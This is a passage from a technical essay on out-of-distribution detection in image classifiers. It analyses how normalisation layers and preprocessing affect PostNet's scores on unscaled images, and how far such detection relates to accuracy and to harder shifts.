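Batch normalisation is a layer that shifts and rescales the outputs of the layer before it, which usually makes training more stable. Take a single unit in the first layer. For image $i$ it computes $u_i + b$, where $u_i$ is a weighted sum of the pixels and $b$ is the bias. Batch normalisation turns this into

$$\gamma \, \frac{(u_i + b) - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

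Here $m$ and $v$ are a mean and a variance of the unit's output, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

In training mode, $m$ and $v$ come from the batch of images that the network is currently processing. If every image in the batch is multiplied by 255, the weighted sums become $255u_i$, their mean becomes $255\bar{u}$ and their variance becomes $255^2 v$. The bias cancels, and the output is

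$$\gamma \, \frac{255\,(u_i - \bar{u})}{\sqrt{255^2 v + \epsilon}} + \beta = \gamma \, \frac{u_i - \bar{u}}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon / 65{,}025}} + \beta$$

This is the output for the scaled batch, except that $\epsilon$ is now 65,025 times smaller. If the variance is 1, the normalised value changes by about 0.0005%. The change is noticeable only when a unit barely varies; for example, it is about 5% at a variance of 0.0001. All later layers receive nearly the same numbers as before, so the network's predictions barely change.

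In evaluation mode, the layer uses averages of $m$ and $v$ stored during training, and the factor doesn't cancel. For example, if the weighted sums for two scaled images are 1 and 3, the stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 1, then both modes give $-1$ and 1 when $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = b = 0$. For the unscaled images, the sums are 255 and 765. Training mode again gives $-1$ and 1, but evaluation mode gives 253 and 763. With stored statistics, the layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about growing confidence still applies to a ReLU network that contains it.

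The cancellation also requires the whole batch to be unscaled. If the two scaled and two unscaled images share a batch in training mode, the outputs are about $-0.819$ and $-0.812$ for the scaled images and $-0.003$ and 1.634 for the unscaled ones. The outputs for the two scaled images are almost identical, which would probably ruin the classifier's accuracy on them.

PostNet has a batch normalisation layer between its encoder and its densities. Charpentier and colleagues found that it made training more stable because it helps place the features where the densities aren't zero. When they added flows to an already trained encoder, accuracy on the motor data was 98.4% with the layer and 15.1% without it. In training mode, the layer would move a batch of unscaled shoe images back to where the densities are high. PostNet's score of 100 on unscaled images therefore suggests that the layer used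 stored statistics during testing.

### An odd result for dropout with VGG16

One method in the Posterior Network paper has almost identical scores on scaled and unscaled SVHN. All the models in this table use VGG16 with batch normalisation and were trained on random splits of CIFAR10, for which the chance score is about 31.6.

| Method | Aleatoric, scaled | Aleatoric, unscaled | Epistemic, scaled | Epistemic, unscaled |
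|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 51.39 | 51.38 | 53.64 | 53.66 |
| Prior Network, KL | 43.96 | 18.14 | 43.23 | 19.12 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 53.61 | 29.07 | 49.37 | 24.84 |
| PostNet | 80.21 | 91.35 | 77.71 | 99.25 |

A factor of 255 would be unlikely to leave both of dropout's scores unchanged to within 0.02 by coincidence. The scores are well above chance and well below 100, so they haven't hit a limit. But with the small network, for which Charpentier and colleagues mention no batch normalisation, dropout's aleatoric score fell from 72.9 to 28.3.

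A possible explanation is that batch normalisation was in training mode while dropout was sampling. In PyTorch, which Charpentier and colleagues used, dropout is normally active only in training mode. The easiest way to turn it on for testing is to put the whole model in training mode, but then batch normalisation also uses the current batch's statistics. A batch of unscaled house numbers would then produce nearly the same predictions as a scaled one, and random dropout could account for the remaining differences of 0.01 and 0.02. Prior Networks, PostNet and the VGG16 ensemble don't sample with dropout, so they don't need training mode during testing. The ensemble's score did fall on unscaled images.

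It is easy to put batch normalisation in training mode by mistake when keeping dropout on at test time. One reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Using nn.Dropout2d at eval() time (for modelling uncertainty)* recommends putting the model in training mode whenever dropout should stay on. A user in another thread, *Using dropout in evaluation mode*, did this with a network that had batch normalisation, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 63%. The solution in *Turn off batch-norm but leave dropout on* is to switch just the batch normalisation layers back to evaluation mode. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.mc_dropout* also controls the dropout layers separately from the rest of the model.

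The VGG16 dropout model showed no such collapse, with an accuracy of 82.8%, close to PostNet's 84.8%. The explanation could still hold, because large random batches of CIFAR10 test images have about the same statistics as the training data. Small batches, or batches with only one class, could lower accuracy much more.

At least one other explanation fits the scores equally well: the test may have accidentally used the scaled images twice for this model. Charpentier and colleagues don't specify the mode of the batch normalisation layers, so the cause is unconfirmed. Their released code could settle the question if it includes the dropout model. Otherwise, one could retrain the network and test it with dropout on and batch normalisation in evaluation mode. If the scores on scaled and unscaled images then differed, the training-mode explanation would be much more likely.

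### Layer normalisation and feature length

Layer normalisation uses the mean and variance of all the units in a layer for a single image. It uses no batch or stored statistics, so it works the same way in training and testing. If the layer before it has no biases, multiplying the image by 255 multiplies every unit's output by 255, and normalisation then cancels this factor, except for the effect of $\epsilon$, the small constant added to the variance.

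Biases complicate this because they differ from unit to unit. Suppose three units have weighted sums of 1, 2 and 3 and biases of 1, 0 and 0.

| Image multiplied by | Outputs before normalisation | Outputs after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 3 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |
| 255 | 256, 510, 765 | −1.22, 0.00, 1.23 |
| 2,550 | 2,551, 5,100, 7,650 | −1.22, 0.00, 1.22 |

The first increase in an image's pixel values changes a normalisation layer's output because it makes the bias negligible, but the next increase has almost no effect. If a network has such a layer near its input, neither its confidence nor its features' distance from the training data can keep growing as an image gets brighter. A density-based model built on those features might therefore not detect unscaled images.

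Some methods instead rescale the features at the end of the network, dividing each feature vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) and one 255 times as long, (765, 1,020), both become (0.6, 0.8). *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) does this before measuring how far an image's features are from those of each class. Ray's stated reasons are numerical stability and a better spread of the features, but the step also removes most of the information that the OODom test relies on.

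In *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) score an image by how central its features are to a class. The score, lens depth, is the share of pairs of training points for which the image's features are no further from either point than the two points are from each other. At first, their distance measure ignored the gap between the image's features and the nearest training point, so features arbitrarily far from the training data could keep a high score. They then added this gap to the distance, and the score now approaches zero far from the data.

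However, their reported result for a FashionMNIST classifier uses features of length 1, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The features of unscaled images therefore can't end up far away, so the fix can't help with these images as intended. Nguyen and colleagues found that dividing features by their length slightly improved detection of MNIST digits and made no significant difference for CIFAR10 with SVHN. Dividing by the length could therefore decide the result for unscaled images, even though it hardly matters for scaled ones.

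### The order of preprocessing steps

Many image pipelines divide pixel values by 255 and then standardise each colour channel by subtracting the mean of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. For the red channel of CIFAR10, Ray gives a mean of 0.4914 and a standard deviation of 0.2023. The word "unscaled" could describe the output of several procedures that give the network very different values.

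| Procedure | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 255, then standardise | −2.43 | 0.04 | 2.51 |
| Standardise without dividing | −2.43 | 628 | 1,258 |
| Divide, standardise, then multiply by 255 | −619 | 10.8 | 641 |
| Clip to [0, 1] without dividing, then standardise | −2.43 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Skipping the division leaves black pixels at their normal value and makes all other pixels extremely bright. Multiplying at the end makes black pixels extreme too, while mid-grey pixels stay fairly close to the normal range. The two procedures would therefore turn a Japanese character on a black background into very different inputs.

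Clipping sets any value above 1 to 1. Stored pixels are whole numbers, so in an unscaled image black stays at 0 and everything else becomes white. A KMNIST character would still be recognisable, but a colour photograph would be almost entirely white, because few of its pixels are exactly 0. All of these images would be within the valid range, so they wouldn't be an OODom test.

The choice of statistics matters just as much. If the foreign images have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$ on the [0, 1] scale, standardising the unscaled versions with their own statistics gives

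$$\frac{255x - 255m}{255s} = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Normalising the foreign images with their own statistics cancels the scaling factor exactly, as training-mode batch normalisation nearly does. Normalising this way also makes the scaled test harder, because it removes differences in average brightness and contrast between the datasets. A working system would have to use statistics from the training data, since nobody would know in advance which inputs were foreign.

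### What do papers report?

Nguyen and colleagues report that they standardise both ID and foreign images with the training set's mean and standard deviation, and use the same statistics in the batch normalisation layers during testing. This rules out the two main ways a scaling factor could disappear before the final features.

Ray preprocesses every image in the same way, using CIFAR10 statistics, so that distances between features are comparable. One of Ray's foreign sets consists of random noise with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The noise is clipped to [0, 1] before standardising, so about 32% of the values are exactly 0 or 1 and none fall outside the valid range. Ray calls this set an "extreme distributional shift" because of its content, unlike the OODom set, which is extreme in scale.

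The main text of *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) gives the dataset sizes and network for a test of a FashionMNIST classifier on KMNIST, but not the pixel scale. The AUROC for mutual information is 72.4. To compare this with another KMNIST score, a reader would need to know that both tests used the same scale and statistics. Charpentier and colleagues give the pixel ranges clearly, but the VGG16 dropout result shows that the input range isn't enough to interpret a score, and readers also need to know which statistics the network used.

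### Resizing, colour and noise

Even when all images have the same scale, a method can detect foreign ones by traces of their preprocessing. Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail, and enlarging one blurs it. If only the foreign images have been resized, a method could separate the datasets by sharpness alone. Ray resizes all images to 32 × 32, but this shouldn't alter SVHN images that already have this size. The celebrity photographs in the NatPN experiments are larger, so they must be shrunk for a CIFAR10 classifier.

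Converting grey images to colour leaves a clearer trace. The usual method copies the grey value into the red, green and blue channels, so the difference between red and green is zero at every pixel. This is rare in colour photographs, and a single unit in the first layer can compute the difference. A CIFAR10 classifier tested on MNIST digits could therefore detect them without representing their shape. The pairs that Charpentier and colleagues chose avoid both problems, but the datasets can still differ in sharpness or compression because their creators made them differently.

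Image traits such as sharpness and compression matter more when a detector is trained on part of a foreign dataset. Ray trains the final part of the detector on a mix that includes 5,000 SVHN test images and evaluates it on the other 21,032. The detector can learn anything that SVHN images have in common, including these traits, so its SVHN score is not directly comparable with that of an ensemble that never saw SVHN.

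In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) tune their model without an out-of-distribution dataset. They add noise to ordinary validation images, treat the noisy copies as out-of-distribution, and stop training when the model best separates the copies from the originals. Both show the same objects, so this rule favours a model that is sensitive to fine texture. That may help on SVHN, but it isn't evidence that the model represents unfamiliar objects as unfamiliar.

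### Separating scale from content

To find out what a method responds to, testers could multiply both the ID and the foreign images by a range of factors, such as 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 10 and 255, and plot each group's uncertainty. The ID images multiplied by 255 are the control missing from the original design. The factors in between would show where the uncertainty changes and whether it changes at the same point for both groups.

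A small example shows why the two original tests aren't enough. It uses the earlier one-feature model with a bias-free encoder, but keeps only the model's density for the digit 3. On the scaled route, a 3 has a feature value of 1 and a shoe has a feature value of 0.3.

| Factor | Evidence for the digit | Evidence for the shoe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,479 | 1,657 |
| 1 | 1,016 | 1,602 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 1,118 |
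| 10 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| 255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The OODom test compares the digit at a scaling factor of 1 with the shoe at 255. The model passes, assigning 1,016 counts of evidence to the digit and none to the shoe. But whenever both images have the same factor, the shoe gets at least as much evidence as the digit, so the model passes only because the images differ in brightness.

Factors below 1 are useful because the images stay within the valid range. A digit at half brightness is still a good digit, so a method that becomes very uncertain about it is probably too sensitive to contrast. Very small factors also correspond to a realistic mistake, in which a programmer divides by 255 after a library function has already done so. All the pixel values then fall below 0.004, which makes the images almost black, and a check for values above 1 wouldn't catch them. The theorem about inputs far from the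 data doesn't cover this case either, because it is about factors that grow. In the example above, a nearly black image would get about 1,676 counts, more than a normal digit.

A sweep would also show whether normalisation cancels the scaling factor, because the curves would then be almost flat. For the VGG16 dropout model, one more test at a factor of 10 would help check whether batch normalisation ran in training mode, since the scores should then be the same again.

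Charpentier and colleagues report image tests at only two scaling factors, 1 and 255. They also blend one MNIST digit gradually into another, with 20 images between each pair. PostNet's predictions are confident for the clean digits and have less evidence for the blends. In another test, CIFAR10 classifiers are given images with 15 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. PostNet's average evidence falls more than that of the other methods as the distortions get stronger, but the average covers all 15 kinds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of brightness or contrast.

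## Why can detection be near-perfect while accuracy stays moderate?

With its small CIFAR10 network, PostNet mislabels almost a quarter of the test images but scores 100 at detecting unscaled SVHN images. Both results are possible because accuracy is the share of in-distribution (ID) images that get the correct label, while the detection score depends only on whether ID images rank above out-of-distribution images by certainty.

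Suppose PostNet labels a photograph of a cat as a dog and gives it a total evidence of 40. An unscaled house number has a total of 10, the lowest possible with ten classes. The cat photograph ranks above the house number, so the wrong label doesn't lower the detection score. Accuracy doesn't include the house number, because it has no correct label.

### A perfect detector for a classifier that guesses

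A classifier that picks one of ten classes at random is right about 10% of the time. One can turn the simple check for pixels above 1 into a certainty score for this classifier:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every pixel of } x \text{ is at most } 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every scaled ID image gets a certainty of 1 and almost every unscaled image gets 0, so the guessing classifier scores about 100 on the out-of-domain (OODom) test. For scaled out-of-distribution images, detection is only at chance, because they get the same certainty as the ID images.

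Conversely, a classifier that labels every ID image correctly but reports the same certainty for every image, ID or OOD, has perfect accuracy and a detection score at chance.

The label and the certainty usually come from the same network, but accuracy can still change without affecting the detection scores. For example, we could shift the outputs of a PostNet trained on MNIST by one class, so that evidence for 0 counts as evidence for 1, evidence for 1 as evidence for 2, and so on. The total evidence and the highest expected probability would stay the same for every image, so all the detection scores would too, but accuracy would fall from 99.28% to at most 0.72%.

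These examples prove that neither accuracy nor detection performance determines the other. They could still be correlated in trained networks, since both depend on the same features.

### PostNet with different encoders

Charpentier and colleagues trained PostNet on CIFAR10 with four encoders: their own small convolutional network, the older AlexNet, VGG16 and a ResNet. The detection scores below are epistemic AUC-PR, on which random guessing would score about 31.6.

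| Encoder | Accuracy | Scaled SVHN | Unscaled SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 78.58 | 57.72 | 100.00 |
| AlexNet | 80.81 | 67.05 | 99.64 |
| VGG16 | 84.85 | 77.71 | 99.25 |
| ResNet | 87.86 | 72.25 | 99.94 |

Accuracy differs by nine points across the four models, but their detection scores on unscaled images are all within a point of perfect. On scaled images, detection improves with accuracy for the first three encoders, then drops by more than five points for the ResNet, which is the most accurate. The aleatoric scores follow accuracy more closely, at 72.2, 73.4, 80.2 and 79.9. Four models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out.

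The same paper also has a result for PostNet with a small convolutional encoder. That version's accuracy is 76.5%, about two points lower than that of the version in the table, but its score on scaled SVHN is 72.8, 15 points higher. Charpentier and colleagues don't explain the difference.

On Sensorless Drive, the motor dataset, three methods have almost the same accuracy but very different detection scores. The ensemble, the reverse-KL Prior Network and a PostNet with a more flexible flow are all between 99.3% and 99.6% accurate. Their scores for detecting the held-out classes are 50.6, 38.1 and 88.7 respectively, and chance is about 47.4.

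### Changing the density

PostNet can also model the density of each class with a mixture of Gaussians, which is a sum of several bell-shaped curves. The table compares mixtures of two and ten Gaussians with the default radial flow, using the small encoders. The foreign images come from KMNIST for the MNIST models and from SVHN for the CIFAR10 models.

| Training data | Density | Accuracy | Scaled | Unscaled |
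|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Radial flow | 99.28 | 94.59 | 100.00 |
| MNIST | Ten Gaussians | 99.22 | 81.12 | 100.00 |
| MNIST | Two Gaussians | 76.41 | 73.34 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 | Radial flow | 76.46 | 72.82 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 | Ten Gaussians | 71.63 | 56.28 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 | Two Gaussians | 44.70 | 47.45 | 99.96 |

With two Gaussians per class, the CIFAR10 model misclassifies more than half of the test images but still detects unscaled SVHN images almost perfectly. Its accuracy has a standard error of 5.9 points, so some runs were much less accurate than others.

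The first two MNIST models are equally accurate, but their detection scores on scaled KMNIST differ by 13 points, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection of scaled images. Poor accuracy may well harm detection, though, because images the model mislabels can rank among the foreign ones.

The MNIST model with two Gaussians mislabels 23.6% of the digits. If all of these ranked below every KMNIST character and all the other digits ranked above, a rough calculation puts the score at about 80. The actual score is 73.3, so the mislabelled digits could account for most of the loss. They would not lower the score on the unscaled test as long as they kept a little evidence, because unscaled characters have practically none.

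### Changing the number of features

Charpentier and colleagues also plot accuracy beside the scaled and unscaled scores for PostNets with 2, 6, 10 and 32 features. On MNIST, performance stayed high with 6 and 10 features and dropped with 32. They found that PostNet generally needs no more features than classes.

In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues report exact numbers for a larger search over the number of features, the evidence budget and the type of flow. The rows below are extreme cases, and most models in the search had fairly good uncertainty estimates.

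| Training data | Features | Evidence budget | Flow | Accuracy | Scaled | Unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 1 | 8 radial layers | 10.05 | 23.46 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | Number of training images | 8 radial layers | 88.02 | 40.98 | 60.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 16 | Number of training images | 4 autoregressive layers | 88.02 | 72.46 | 99.90 |
| MNIST | 4 | 1 | 8 radial layers | 61.92 | 87.66 | 100.00 |
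| MNIST | 32 | Exponential in the number of features | 8 radial layers | 99.35 | 64.15 | 100.00 |

The CIFAR10 model in the first row resembles the guessing classifier, except that it was trained. It labels photographs no better than chance and probably detects scaled house numbers worse than chance, but it detects unscaled ones perfectly. Training apparently failed, possibly because a budget of 1 is very small for 32 features.

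The other two CIFAR10 models have the same accuracy to two decimal places, but one scores 60.66 on unscaled images and the other 99.90. On MNIST, the model with 61.92% accuracy detects scaled KMNIST characters much better than the one with 99.35%.

### What does a perfect score support?

Charpentier and colleagues say in the PostNet paper that uncertainty estimates "should be good regardless of the model accuracy", and that this matters even more for less accurate models because they make more mistakes. This is a good reason to want reliable uncertainty from a weak classifier. But those mistakes are wrong labels on ordinary photographs, and a detection score on unscaled house numbers contains no information about them.

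If two methods both score 100, the score also can't show which is better. For example, PostNets with flows of 2, 6 and 10 layers all score 100 on unscaled SVHN, but 69.3, 72.8 and 71.0 on scaled SVHN.

### When accuracy and detection rise together

There is good evidence that more accurate classifiers are often better at detecting less extreme foreign images. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on some classes of a dataset and tested whether they could detect images from the remaining classes. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR10, for instance, it trained on six classes and held out four. Across three methods and several datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

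Some of this correlation probably comes from the datasets themselves. MNIST is easy to classify and its held-out digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on a dataset of varied photographs. So Vaze and colleagues also compared different networks on a single dataset, ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested detection on 1,000 unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes and 1,000 that are less similar. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

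They also raised accuracy deliberately, by training longer, altering the training images in more varied ways and using label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities less extreme. With these changes, and with the largest logit instead of the top probability as the certainty score, a plain classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because detection improved when they changed how the classifier was trained.

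Vaze and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. With unlimited data, minimising the usual cross-entropy loss leads to perfect calibration. They argue that a classifier with lower test error should be closer to perfect calibration, so its low confidence should be a better sign of an unfamiliar class. But calibration only concerns images from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated digit classifier could still give every shoe 99% confidence.

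There is also a simpler reason for accuracy to matter. Since AUROC compares pairs of one ID image and one foreign image, one can split it into a part for correctly labelled ID images and a part for mislabelled ones. If $a$ is the accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured both parts for 56 ImageNet models that share the ResNet-50 design but differ in training. With the top softmax probability as the certainty score, AUROC was 90.7 for images the models labelled correctly and 67.7 for those they mislabelled. With these two values, the formula gives an overall AUROC of 85.2 for a model with 76% accuracy and 88.4 for one with 90% accuracy, even though the second model would be no better at separating either group from foreign images.

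The size of this effect depends on the method. With GRAM, which uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers, both parts were 89.7, so accuracy would make no difference. Accuracy also makes no difference on the OODom test when a method separates the two groups perfectly, because both parts and the total are then 100.

Changes in training can also affect both accuracy and detection. Krumpl and colleagues averaged detection results over 21 methods and eight foreign datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38, but above that level the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Many of the less accurate models had been through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and lowers accuracy on normal ones. The most accurate models often used techniques such as MixUp, which blends training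 images together. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features, so in-distribution and foreign images overlap more.

This partly conflicts with the results of Vaze and colleagues, who improved detection with some similar techniques. Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared different architectures and tested only a few detection methods. Their own main experiments cover only one architecture, so higher accuracy may stop helping at a different point in other networks.

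Two other studies suggest that accuracy alone is a poor guide to detection. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) compares 20 detection methods on 396 classifiers, many of them trained with some wrong labels, and finds that most methods confuse mislabelled ID images with foreign ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses skin-lesion photographs with ink marks as the unfamiliar images. These still have a correct diagnosis, so accuracy can be measured on them. Across ink colours, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with detection by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the centre of the nearest class.

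### Confidence calibration

Testers need to rank ID images against each other to find out whether uncertainty helps identify wrong predictions. Charpentier and colleagues do this with the AUC-PR for separating correct from wrong predictions, which they call confidence calibration. For the epistemic version, Dirichlet-based models rank images by their largest Dirichlet parameter instead of the total evidence.

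Here are two models that give the same labels to three digits and an unscaled shoe but differ in their evidence. For simplicity, both rankings use the same evidence value.

| Image | Evidence, model A | Evidence, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, labelled 3 | 900 | 400 |
| 7, labelled 7 | 400 | 250 |
| 5, labelled 6 | 250 | 900 |
| Unscaled shoe | 10 | 10 |

Both models have an accuracy of 67% and a detection score of 100. Model A gives its mistake a lower certainty than its correct predictions, so its confidence calibration is 100. Model B gives its mistake the highest certainty, so its confidence calibration is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 58.3, the lowest possible here. A person who checked only each model's least certain digit would catch model A's mistake but not model B's.

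This score depends only on the ranking, so despite its name it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. On MNIST, the distilled ensemble has an aleatoric confidence calibration of 99.98 but a Brier score of 72.6, compared with 1.4 for PostNet. The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, so lower is better. The distilled ensemble labels 99.3% of the digits correctly, so its probabilities for the correct digits must be far too low.

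Chance level for this score equals the model's accuracy, so it is fairer to compare how much of the gap between chance and 100 each model closes. For PostNet's four encoders, the epistemic scores close 69% of the gap with the small network, 76% with AlexNet, 82% with VGG16 and 76% with the ResNet. VGG16 also has the best score on scaled SVHN, and the small network has the worst. Ranking mistakes well and detecting scaled SVHN images may therefore depend on some of the same properties of the features, but with only four models this could be a coincidence.

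The two PostNets with two Gaussians per class differ much more. On MNIST, the epistemic confidence calibration is 99.92 at an accuracy of 76.41%, so almost all the mistakes rank below the correct predictions in confidence. Discarding the least certain quarter of the digits would remove nearly all the errors. On CIFAR10, the score is 52.12 at an accuracy of 44.70%, only 13% of the way from the accuracy to 100, so many wrong labels would remain among the most certain predictions.

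## Does success on these tests carry over to harder shifts?

Success on these tests carries over only weakly to harder shifts, and in some experiments not at all. Researchers test image classifiers on at least four kinds of unfamiliar input, and unscaled images are usually the easiest to detect. The table lists these four kinds for a CIFAR10 classifier.

| Test | Example | Does a known label apply? | Main difference from the training images |
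|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled images | House numbers at [0, 255] | No | Size of the pixel values |
| Another dataset (far-OOD) | House numbers at [0, 1] | No | Subject and style |
| Similar classes (near-OOD) | Foxes | No | Subject |
| Corrupted ID images | A blurred frog | Yes | Image quality |

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly don't. This distinction only roughly predicts how hard an input is to detect. A frog image with heavy static may be easier to detect than an image of a house number, while a slightly blurred frog image may be impossible to detect and hardly worth detecting.

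### Similar classes

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark that separates near-OOD from far-OOD sets. For CIFAR10, its near-OOD sets are CIFAR100 and Tiny ImageNet, which the NatPN paper left out because they contain animals and vehicles similar to those in CIFAR10. SVHN, the harder of the two original CIFAR10 tests, is in the easier far-OOD group.

Ray compares 11 existing methods on three foreign sets of increasing similarity to CIFAR10: random noise, SVHN, and about 5,000 images from 50 CIFAR100 classes, such as flowers, insects and household items. The third set leaves out classes with a direct counterpart in CIFAR10, such as foxes and bears, so it is easier than the full CIFAR100. All the classifiers use ResNet-18. The table gives AUROC for nine of the methods (chance is 50).

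| Method | Noise | SVHN | Filtered CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 99.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| ODIN | 95.8 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| Energy score | 94.8 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Evidential network | 93.7 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| Top softmax probability | 91.4 | 85.9 | 82.7 |
| Dropout | 90.5 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 89.3 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.6 | 60.7 | 57.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 74.9 | 72.1 | 64.4 |

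ODIN changes the image slightly and divides the logits by a large number before taking the top probability. The energy score uses the sum of the exponentiated logits. The evidential network is a Dirichlet-based model without a density. The mixture of experts combines five small classifiers that share one encoder.

The ensemble ranks first of the 11 methods on the filtered CIFAR100 images but ninth on noise. A rank correlation measures how well the methods' order on one test set predicts their order on another, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 11 methods, the correlation is 0.00 between noise and SVHN, 0.46 between noise and CIFAR100, and 0.50 between SVHN and CIFAR100.

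The noise test identified the two worst methods but was misleading about the other nine, which is why the rank correlation across all eleven is zero. Mahalanobis distance and the mixture of experts are the two worst on all three sets. Among the other nine, the rank correlation between noise and SVHN is −0.82, so the methods that detect noise best tend to be worse at detecting SVHN images.

These figures are uncertain because most methods were run with a single random seed and several gaps are smaller than one point. The ordinary network classified only 87.1% of CIFAR10 test images correctly and the ensemble 95.3%, so some of the ensemble's lead may come from better-trained networks. The noise also lies within the valid pixel range, so it is only a stand-in for unscaled images.

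### Where SVHN detection stands

Except for the two failures, Ray's 2026 baselines score between 84 and 88 on SVHN. Ray's own method scores 93.7 there and 90.8 on the filtered CIFAR100 images. It trains its final part on 5,000 other SVHN images, but this probably explains little of its lead on SVHN, because a variant that used only noise for this step still scored 92.2.

At a score of 92.2, about one in 13 pairs of a CIFAR10 photograph and a house number is still ranked in the wrong order. On this evidence, scaled SVHN remains a useful test for classifiers trained only on CIFAR10. The AUC-PR scores from 2020 are on a different scale, so they can't be compared directly with these figures to measure progress.

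The unscaled test has been less popular. The NatPN paper kept it and extended it to regression, but OpenOOD v1.5 has no unscaled set, and Ray's "extreme" set is noise clipped to [0, 1]. One likely reason is that several methods already score 100 on unscaled images, so the test cannot rank those methods. Manchingal's 2025 thesis keeps the same dataset pairs and adds noisy and rotated images.

### Corrupted photographs

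A blurred photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog. Unlike a house number, it has a correct label, so testers can check whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. Charpentier and colleagues did this for PostNet with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They averaged the total evidence $\alpha_0$ over all the images at each level $s$ and divided by the average at the mildest level:

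$$\text{relative confidence}(s) = \frac{\text{mean } \alpha_0 \text{ at severity } s}{\text{mean } \alpha_0 \text{ at severity } 1}$$

PostNet's relative confidence fell more than any other tested method's, while its accuracy stayed high. The other methods kept about the same confidence even as their predictions got worse. The NatPN paper repeats the test with clean photographs as the reference, and NatPN's confidence also falls faster than the other methods' confidence. Both papers show these results as curves without exact values.

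This is the best evidence that PostNet's uncertainty responds to subtler shifts than pixel values of 255, but the measure favours PostNet in two ways.

The first is the range of possible values. A Prior Network's targets are a total evidence of 109 for an ID image and 10 for an unfamiliar one. If it meets both exactly, its relative confidence can't fall below 10/109, or about 9%. PostNet's evidence can be as high as 100,000 for a clear image, so its relative confidence could fall to 0.01%. A steeper fall doesn't necessarily mean PostNet is better at ranking corrupted images below clean ones.

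The second problem is that a few images can dominate the mean. Suppose nine images each have an evidence of 1,000 and a tenth has 100,000, for a mean of 10,900. If corruption reduces the tenth to 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean falls by 91%. A detection score for each kind and severity of corruption would avoid both problems.

It is also unclear how much confidence should fall. If a classifier still labels lightly blurred images of frogs correctly, a sharp rise in uncertainty would mostly cause false alarms. The right answer is clearer in an experiment from Manchingal's thesis, which tests a classifier called the Random-Set Neural Network on a handwritten 3 rotated to angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Uncertainty is low between −30 and 30 degrees and high beyond that. This is reasonable, since people do write slanted digits but rarely write them sideways, though the experiment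 covers only one digit.

### Rankings change with the test set

The NatPN paper compares unscaled images with other foreign sets more directly. This table gives the epistemic AUC-PR of its CIFAR10 models. The pools may have different chance levels, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | SVHN | CelebA | Unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 99.9 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| Ensemble | 82.5 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
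| Distilled ensemble | 81.8 | 75.9 | 15.8 |
| PostNet | 79.2 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| NatPN | 77.8 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| Dropout | 73.1 | 71.0 | 49.7 |

The Prior Network used SVHN images as its OOD training examples, which explains why it is best on SVHN and worst on the celebrity photographs in CelebA. The other five methods rank differently on SVHN and on unscaled images. The distilled ensemble drops from second to last, and NatPN rises from fourth to first. On CelebA, the top four of these five are within three points of each other and NatPN's standard error is 3.4, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

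Failing the unscaled test also doesn't imply poor detection of scaled images. The distilled ensemble ranks most unscaled images above real photographs, but it detects scaled house numbers slightly better than PostNet does.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, designed a protocol around this problem. Their OD-test uses three datasets instead of two:

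1. A source dataset supplies the ID images.
2. A second dataset supplies foreign images for choosing the detector's threshold and any other settings.
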